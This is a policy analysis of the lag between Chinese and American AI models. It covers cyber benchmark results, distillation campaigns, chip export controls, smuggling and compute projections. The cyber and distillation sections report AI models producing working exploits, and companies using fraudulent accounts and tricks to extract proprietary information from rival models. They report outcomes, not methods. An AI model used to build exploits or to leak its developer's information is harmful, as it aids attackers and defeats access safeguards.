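Several of these figures describe open-weight models from any country, not specifically Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis considers Llama-2-70B, from the American company Meta, the first open model to approach the frontier, and Meta's models were usually the best open ones until about 2025. This probably explains most of the difference between Epoch's estimates of a three-month lag for open models since 2023 and a seven-month lag for Chinese ones. In the 17-benchmark comparison, counting only Chinese open models made little difference from July 2024 onward but gave clearly longer lags before that.

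The best open models are now nearly all Chinese, so using the open-weight lag to estimate China's lag introduces little error. Raschka estimated that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But China's lead in open models could disappear quickly. A joint report by two US House committees, published in November, mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (House Homeland Security Committee 2026). If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, the open-weight lag would grow even while China was catching up.

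#### A month is worth more than it used to be

The difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays at six months. A Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder found that AI models' time horizons on hacking tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were 5.7 months behind. At the old pace, a model with a 5.7-month lead could do tasks about one and a half times as long as its rival's, and at the new pace it can do tasks twice as long. To keep its lag constant, a follower would have had to speed up as much as the leader.

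### Cybersecurity

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in hacking, where a Chinese open-weight model can do immediate harm. AISI tests models on short tasks that need a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the ranges. Open models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025. AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

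Kimi K3 came out the same month. In *The Last Ones*, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 was therefore far behind the frontier on these cyber tests, although it came within two months of it on the Artificial Analysis index.

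Zhipu's newest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, then narrowed the gap. According to the House committees' report, an American developer found in September that it was about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which was five months old. The committees concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. But in October Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader cyber index. Both findings could be right if the model is unusually good at exploits. The committees want Washington to act against Chinese models, so they had reason to emphasise the more alarming finding. The difference may not matter much to defenders, because Epoch found later that month that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

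### Distillation

American officials attribute much of China's progress to distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a great many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The company can also use the rival's model to grade its own model's answers. Neither method requires the rival's weights, so selling access to a model also gives customers a way to copy some of its skills.

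In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). The Chinese companies bought access through middlemen who ran networks of these accounts. When Anthropic banned some accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that Chinese entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricks to make models reveal proprietary information (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*).

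The most detailed official account came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies it named: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

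These accounts come from a competitor and from a government in a contest with China, but several of them agree on the method and the companies, and the scale is plausible. They give much less evidence of how far distillation improved the Chinese models. Billions of tokens are very few compared with the trillions used in the first stage of training a large model, but they would matter more in the later stages, when developers use a much smaller set of good examples to teach the model to reason and follow instructions.

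Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. In February Lambert thought that constant distillation explained a large part of how open models kept up, but that it was becoming less useful as developers moved to reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks itself. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, *Kimi K3*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, credited the company with skillfully scaling up well-known methods. scaling01 noticed that since about autumn 2025 Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. This could be due to distillation, the relative ease of following a path someone else has found, or a habit of training for that particular index.

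The Decoder thought that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation against Moonshot. A model that learned from Claude's answers would presumably learn little about subjects where Claude's safeguards block answers. But a model would get the same results if its developer had put little work into hacking skills.

The length of a future American lead depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. A company can only distill a model it can access, so one that relies on distillation will always be some months behind. American companies could lengthen that lag by keeping their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If Chinese companies are mainly doing their own research, cutting off access will slow them much less.

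The 2026 crackdown could help settle this, but it is too recent. So far it has consisted mostly of account bans, official warnings and proposals. The House committees' November report recommends that the government and companies share information about such campaigns and that Washington penalize those responsible. The forecast of a nine-month lag that Ahmed reported a week later assumes that such pressure will work. Raschka's figure of a three-month lag in early December shows no effect yet, but Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected long before the September advisory.

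### Has the gap narrowed since January 2025?

How much China appears to have caught up depends on the starting date. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek's V3, released in late December 2024, was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap yaroslavvb found. A few weeks later, DeepSeek's R1 matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had set only 4.3 months before. The gap has therefore narrowed a great deal if measured from V3, but not if measured from R1.

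R1 is the fairer starting point for a count from January 2025, but it was an exceptional release. DeepSeek had quickly copied a new kind of model, which reasons at length before it answers, while several American companies were still working on theirs. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest at that time and gradually widened up to the spring of 2026. The Artificial Analysis figures have mostly stayed between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026, apart from the brief low when Kimi K3 came out. In cybersecurity, the gap narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in the summer of 2026, and Epoch's October figure suggests that it has stopped narrowing. In February, Lambert estimated that the gap was holding steady at about six months.

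The lag has probably been roughly steady, at about six months on tests that developers could not easily prepare for and about three months on the most popular ones. Each new Chinese flagship shortens it by a month or two, and the next American release restores it. Because models now improve faster, the same lag in months means that the leading American models have a larger lead in capability than they had in January 2025. Chinese companies are therefore little closer to the frontier after nearly two years of catching up, which is some evidence that more time alone will not bring them level by the early 2030s. But they were short of advanced chips during those two years, and whether that shortage will last is a separate question.

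## Records of chips and export controls

Chinese AI companies have been short of advanced chips since 2022, but much less so than American officials intended. They have bought chips that were still legal to export, smuggled in banned ones, rented computing power in other countries, and used chips made in China. The US government has tried to close most of these routes, usually a year or more after Chinese buyers found them.

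### What each rule restricted

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued its first broad rule on chip exports to China. Exporters needed a licence for chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Data exchange matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia responded by slowing the data links of its A100 and H100 chips while leaving their arithmetic speed almost unchanged. It legally sold the altered versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese companies for about a year.

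The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), closed that gap in October 2023. BIS dropped the test for data links and judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

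TPP = 2,000 × 8 = 16,000.

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's TPP but faster memory. It was poor for training but good for running finished models (inference), because memory speed often limits inference.

The 2023 update has also required a licence since that November to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the buyer is located. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore couldn't legally buy H100s without a licence, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company that had bought them.

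In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended American authority over chipmaking tools that other countries build with American technology. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, but Chinese companies had already bought large stocks of it.

The Biden administration's last attempt to control chip exports was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that countries and companies that accepted security conditions would get American chips and models. Most other countries would face limits. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it, after protests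 from industry and allied governments. The rule would have limited how many chips countries like Malaysia could import, so its withdrawal left the route through Southeast Asia open.

In April 2025 the administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). In July it let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to restart China's shipments of vital supply-chain materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and by September it was reportedly telling large technology companies to avoid Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.

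In January 2026 Washington went further and agreed to consider licences for a much better chip, Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out case-by-case licence review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Exporters could send China at most half as many units of a product as they had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test every shipment in the United States, and buyers had to screen remote users. The policy applied only to exports from the United States, and the bureau would still normally refuse permission to send the same chips to China from a third country.

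### Remote access and Megaspeed

BIS finally dealt with rented chips on 16 November 2026, when it filed an interim final rule with the number RIN 0694-AK50. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. In H100s, that is

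12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips,

which is tiny compared with the clusters that train frontier models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS tried to anticipate evasion. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Advanced chips also need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand unless the recipient is an American company. The rule will also make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

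Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Export rules do little to restrict chips that never leave the country. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on cloud access, in January, and in late November several export-control bills were on track to be included in the year-end defence legislation.

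A week after filing the rule, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to its Entity List. Selling American technology to listed companies requires a licence, which BIS normally refuses. The listing also covers six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, one of them reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users, but did not claim to have proved that they had. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips.

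Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not list it until 17 months after Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list in June 2025. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick that billions of dollars' worth of American chips had gone to Megaspeed, which he called a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned cloud company (Cotton (2025)). Commerce listed Megaspeed only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job in a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) mentions reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

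The listing may also have a gap because it omits the usual footnote covering foreign-made products that contain American technology, as Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out. BIS says that all advanced AI chips are covered anyway (Pereira, 2026, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries that are not on the list. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to cover such affiliates but then suspended it until 9 November 2026, unless it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

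### Counting China's chips

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The usual method, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. This ignores memory, so it makes the H20 look much worse at inference than it is. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how Chinese companies use American chips unless it requires cloud providers to identify their customers.

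Domestic production is the smallest source relative to the attention it gets. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If memory limits both companies, Nvidia's output is about

73 × 3 ≈ 220

times Huawei's. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave a similar picture to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he put the best American-designed chips at about four times the ability of the best Chinese ones and their production at probably a hundred times as large, which makes a factor of 400. CFR calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, so none of these figures is the ratio of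 American to Chinese compute.

Huawei's largest known sites give a more concrete idea of the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the company's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computers. In November 2026 Epoch put that at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is about as large as the record holder of August 2024, which had 80,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, so it is 27 months behind. The record has doubled every seven months, which gives the same answer:

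7 × log₂(1 / 0.07) ≈ 27 months.

Chinese models were only about six months behind at the time. Better methods and distillation probably explain part of the difference, but Chinese companies also have many chips that Huawei didn't make.

Smuggling appears to be the largest of these other sources that anyone has measured. Nanos and his co-authors estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Their public evidence is trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in China's figure.

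Some of these would be ordinary servers, which are legal, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines. A server full of licensed H200s would be expensive too, but under the January rule those should come from the United States. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 and believe that even more chips come through the United States. The price evidence is fairly convincing, though the 1.5-gigawatt total also relies on private sources that outsiders can't check.

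The table puts these quantities in one unit. The figure for smuggled chips assumes that they need as much power per H100-equivalent as Horinger's chips, about 2.1 kilowatts. Recent Nvidia chips need less, so the figure is probably too low, unless SemiAnalysis included power for cooling.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Limit for remote access without a licence | about 750 |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
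| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | about 700,000 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million |

Legal purchases and remote access are harder to count. Chinese companies still own A800s, H800s and H20s, and they received some H200s in 2026 before shipments stopped. In a warning about what the policy allowed, CFR estimated that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Rented chips don't appear in Chinese trade data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted large systems by location and found 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, but it cautions that a system's location does not show who is using it.

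Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented chips, from six to twelve in 2027. If American compute is the same in both cases, smuggling, remote access and H200 licences supply about half of the compute Chinese companies would have without strict enforcement. The share is smaller if growth in American compute accounts for part of the change.

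### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the models that alarmed Washington in January 2025, ran on chips that slipped through the first rule. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had built to satisfy the 2022 limits. The job took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months, and DeepSeek priced it at a rental rate of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.6 million.

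Headlines reported this figure as "$6 million." It covers only the final training run of V3, leaving out earlier research, experiments and the price of the company's chips. It also excludes R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. The company later said that this further training cost $294,000, on 512 H800s.

Dario Amodei concluded that month that Washington needed stricter controls. He wrote that training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year for everyone, and that V3 was roughly on that trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so he argued that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He also cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20, and these would have cost around a billion dollars. He argued that companies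 spend the savings from cheaper training on better models, so they need more chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and probably to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thought China would struggle to smuggle that many.

Critics of the export controls saw DeepSeek as a company that had found ways to manage without the best chips after being denied them. Its engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow data links. Jin and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as evidence that China can innovate under constraint, and report that Chinese researchers paid more attention to efficient training and inference after 2022.

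Both accounts of V3 are plausible, but the critics must also assume that the leader can't use the same methods, since otherwise efficiency doesn't help a follower catch up. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of an American policy.

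By late 2026 a single American site had more than a million H100-equivalents, as Amodei had expected, but the gap between American and Chinese models had not opened up, which weakens his argument. He could reply that the controls leaked, and the smuggling figures support him. His argument also assumes that China can't steal the finished model, though even if it did, it would need a great many chips to run as many copies as the American companies could.

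The 2,048 H800s used to train V3 amount to almost 33 million TPP, nearly three times the limit in the new remote-access rule, so an operator in Malaysia would now need a licence to rent DeepSeek a cluster of that size.

### Do controls bind or speed up self-reliance?

Chhabra told the Senate that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" China's AI development, and asked where the competition would stand without them. Huang argues that stricter controls push China toward self-reliance, so the US loses the chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Each man's company would gain if Washington took his advice.

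Sources disagree about what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers, every H200 sold in China takes an order from it and slows it down. If Huawei sells everything it can make, each H200 adds to China's total. The evidence so far points to limited supply. Huawei is short of memory chips, and its manufacturers lack the best lithography machines. Even an analyst quoted in the state-run Global Times names those machines as a remaining bottleneck and expects the gap in top models to persist for some time (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

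Customers matter more over a longer period because their money pays for factories and they find faults in software. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for using Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. A shortage of Western chips forces them to help fix the problems. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that the company still served most of its users on Western hardware. By November 2026 an open-source project listed several Huawei systems that could run DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That is progress in inference, which is easier to move to new chips than training.

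Jin and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence that controls change Chinese behaviour. Around major American policy announcements, developers made more copies of China-linked language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The rise was 0.143 copies per project per week, or one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference is real but small, and it concerns software. The release of ChatGPT could also explain it. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rule, and OpenAI didn't offer it in China, so Chinese developers had a good reason to turn to open models even without the chip controls.

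China's drive for self-reliance also began before the controls. Its Five-Year Plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 both made it a national priority. In 2025 Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips just after Washington had loosened the controls, which is harder to explain if the controls are the main cause of the drive. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to promote self-reliance. This weakens Huang's case, since China can't become dependent on chips that its government turns down. It also means the controls are not the only reason Chinese companies have fewer Nvidia chips than they want. Many of these companies evidently do want the chips, since buyers pay smugglers $400,000 for a server.

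The strongest evidence for self-reliance would be a frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and internet company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems. A model that large could still be well behind the frontier. If several companies trained competitive models this way at a reasonable cost, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that export controls constrain Chinese AI development.

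If the controls speed up self-reliance, Huawei's chip output should grow faster than the company had planned before the H200 shipments stopped, but this would require new factories and take several years to see. Higher sales would prove little, since Huawei may already be selling every chip it makes. If the controls constrain Chinese AI companies, their models should fall further behind American ones within a year or so, but the crackdown on distillation started at almost the same time and could have the same effect. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by comparing Chinese companies that rented most of their chips abroad with those that owned theirs.

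The record up to 2026 better fits the view that the controls constrain China but Washington has enforced them badly. China has had far less compute than the United States, and much of what it had came through gaps in the rules. However, the controls have not visibly lengthened the lag of its models, and the argument that they speed up Chinese self-reliance is mostly about the 2030s. The controls can also do both, constraining China now and speeding up its self-reliance. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that the latest restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and so add to Beijing's incentive to make its own. A control that sets China back a year in 2028 could therefore help it in 2034, so whether the control is worthwhile depends on when AGI arrives.

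The newest rule had changed the market by early December. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. After 17 February, when operators must have a licence or risk losing access to American chips, it will be easier to judge how much Chinese companies relied on rented chips.

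## Projections of computing power into the 2030s

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the size of the American lead will depend partly on how much computing power each country has by then. Those amounts depend on how strictly Washington enforces its rules and how many good chips Chinese factories can make. In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how both factors would change the ratio of American compute to the compute Chinese companies can use, up to 2030.

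### Rhodium Group's scenarios

In Rhodium's transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. The compute ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5, or to 3 if China also expands its own chip production.

In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress crack down on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200. That doubles the ratio of US to Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if production grows as fast as the optimists expect.

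The figures for 2030 are easier to compare when inverted, so that they show Chinese compute as a share of American compute.

| US policy | Weak Chinese chip production | Strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 1/5 = 20% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Strict | 1/17 = 6% | 1/5 = 20% |

A lenient American policy adds about 14 percentage points in either column, and strong Chinese chip production adds about 14 points in either row. The two therefore matter about equally by 2030, at least if American compute is similar in all four cases. Rhodium's ratios are rounded, so the match is probably less exact than it looks. If Washington enforced its rules well for four years but Chinese production was strong, the ratio would be 5, the same as if Washington were lenient and Chinese production were weak.

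Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of White House technology advisers to keep the United States from committing fully to either policy. The result could therefore fall across most of the range from 3 to 17.

### Shares of the world's chips

The fivefold American advantage in *Why America Wins* came from the AI Futures Project's estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. The project expected these shares to hold through 2027. Export controls raised the cost of computing power for Chinese companies by about 60 percent, and those companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies were.

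The compute ratio between the leading American and Chinese developers can be much larger or smaller than a national ratio of 5. *AI 2027* estimates that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It assumes that China would pool most of its chips in one national project with 10 percent of the world total, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent. The ratio between the two would then be only 1.5 to 2, which is why *AI 2027* keeps China within a few months of the frontier.

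So far, China has not pooled its chips, while American compute is concentrating in two companies. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with slightly less. He expected both to end the year with more than 5 gigawatts, and to be taking half of all new compute in the world by the end of 2027. The leading Chinese AI companies have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has significantly more. The 5 gigawatts expected for Anthropic by the end of 2026 is 25 to 50 times the capacity of a typical leading Chinese company.

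Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington acts against evasion and distillation in time to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, so China would match an American breakthrough of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington does little and Chinese models stay a few months behind, even though China still makes few good chips. Anthropic cites a study that found tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, close to Rhodium's figure of 12 times for 2027. Both futures assume that Chinese chip production remains weak, which is reasonable for 2028 but makes them of little use for projecting the 2030s.

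Patel also expects China to remain short of chips through 2028, with less than 10 percent of the electrical capacity added for AI each year and at most 30 gigawatts in total. He expects a steep rise after that. When his host asked whether China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, he called it "completely reasonable", though some of the chips might be foreign. If most were Chinese, he thought the 50 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips.

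Patel expects the world to add 90 to 100 gigawatts that year. If this total includes China's 50, the rest of the world would add only about two to two and a half times as much computing power as China. If it doesn't, the rest of the world would add about five times as much. Both ratios cover only new chips, and the ratio of installed chips would take several years of such additions to fall as far. Patel was also agreeing to a number that someone else had suggested. Still, his answer is much closer to Rhodium's strong-production case than to its weak one.

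### Lithography

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells and China cannot buy. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon. They can print circuits of the 7-nanometre class, but only by exposing the same layer several times, which is slow and causes more defects.

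Transistor density limits how good Chinese chips can be. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030 because it doesn't expect Chinese lithography machines to make a difference before then.

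The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when China could produce its own advanced lithography machines. It concludes that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV machines and from the late 2030s for EUV machines on a commercial scale. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked and has state funding, so these dates are starting points that can shift.

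Five weeks later, news from Shanghai seemed to contradict the DUV date. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that a state-backed company had begun mass-producing immersion machines. The chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were to receive the first ones in 2026. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day. But *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described the production as a step toward limited commercial deployment. A week after that, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the target at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

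Five machines a year is not commercial scale, so the June forecast could still be right. But the news makes the early 2030s look more plausible for DUV, since the hardest step in many manufacturing programmes is getting the first reliable machine into a customer's factory. SMIC will have to use these machines for a while before it is clear whether they are reliable.

EUV is much further off. James reported in August that China's prototype had not made any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver several hundred watts. Brighter light exposes more wafers per hour, so a factory could not make chips economically with 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimated that the source was three to five years from mass production. That would be 2029 to 2031 for the light source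 alone, which is consistent with a complete machine in the mid-2030s or later.

China's existing factories are also vulnerable because most of their equipment is foreign. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress was considering for the year-end defence legislation, would press the Netherlands and Japan to end servicing and spare-part sales for restricted machines in China. Without maintenance the machines would degrade and eventually fail, according to Goujon and colleagues. China could retaliate by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which chip-equipment makers need. Chinese suppliers are replacing some of the foreign tools. The top five Chinese suppliers' sales have grown about 36 percent a year since mid-2024, while the five leading foreign companies' sales in China have shrunk about 3 percent a year. The largest Chinese supplier makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines.

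### Memory and yield

Epoch AI thinks a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will limit Chinese chip output more than lithography will over the next two years. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all HBM, and Epoch expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026.

Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Half of Huawei's chips will use slower memory that is easier to get in China. These chips are suited to processing a user's prompt, which requires moving less data per calculation than generating the response.

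CXMT is trying to fill the gap and planned to mass-produce HBM3, the generation that Nvidia used in the H100, in 2026. Chinese HBM is still about two generations behind. Epoch expects production to rise quickly, cutting Nvidia's 73-fold advantage in usable memory to 11-fold by 2028. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte will grow to ninefold. In 2028 Nvidia's output would therefore still be about

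11 × 9 ≈ 100

times Huawei's, if Huawei used only Chinese memory. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, Epoch thinks its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

A third limit is yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that SMIC's yield on 7-nanometre chips was below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for TSMC. Large chips suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's 2025 chip had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip has two of about 400. If half of the smaller pieces worked, the same density of defects would leave only

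0.5^(665 / 400) ≈ 0.32

of the larger ones usable. Huawei probably accepted smaller pieces in order to throw away fewer of them.

Yield explains much of the spread in forecasts of China's AI chip production in 2027. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Huawei chips that year. Part of the difference depends on whether Huawei's AI chips get a quarter or half of China's 7-nanometre capacity, which also has to supply Huawei's phones. That choice can only double output, so the rest of the fivefold difference must come mostly from yield. In 2025, SemiAnalysis was more optimistic, expecting SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processors a year, but they would be of little use without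 memory.

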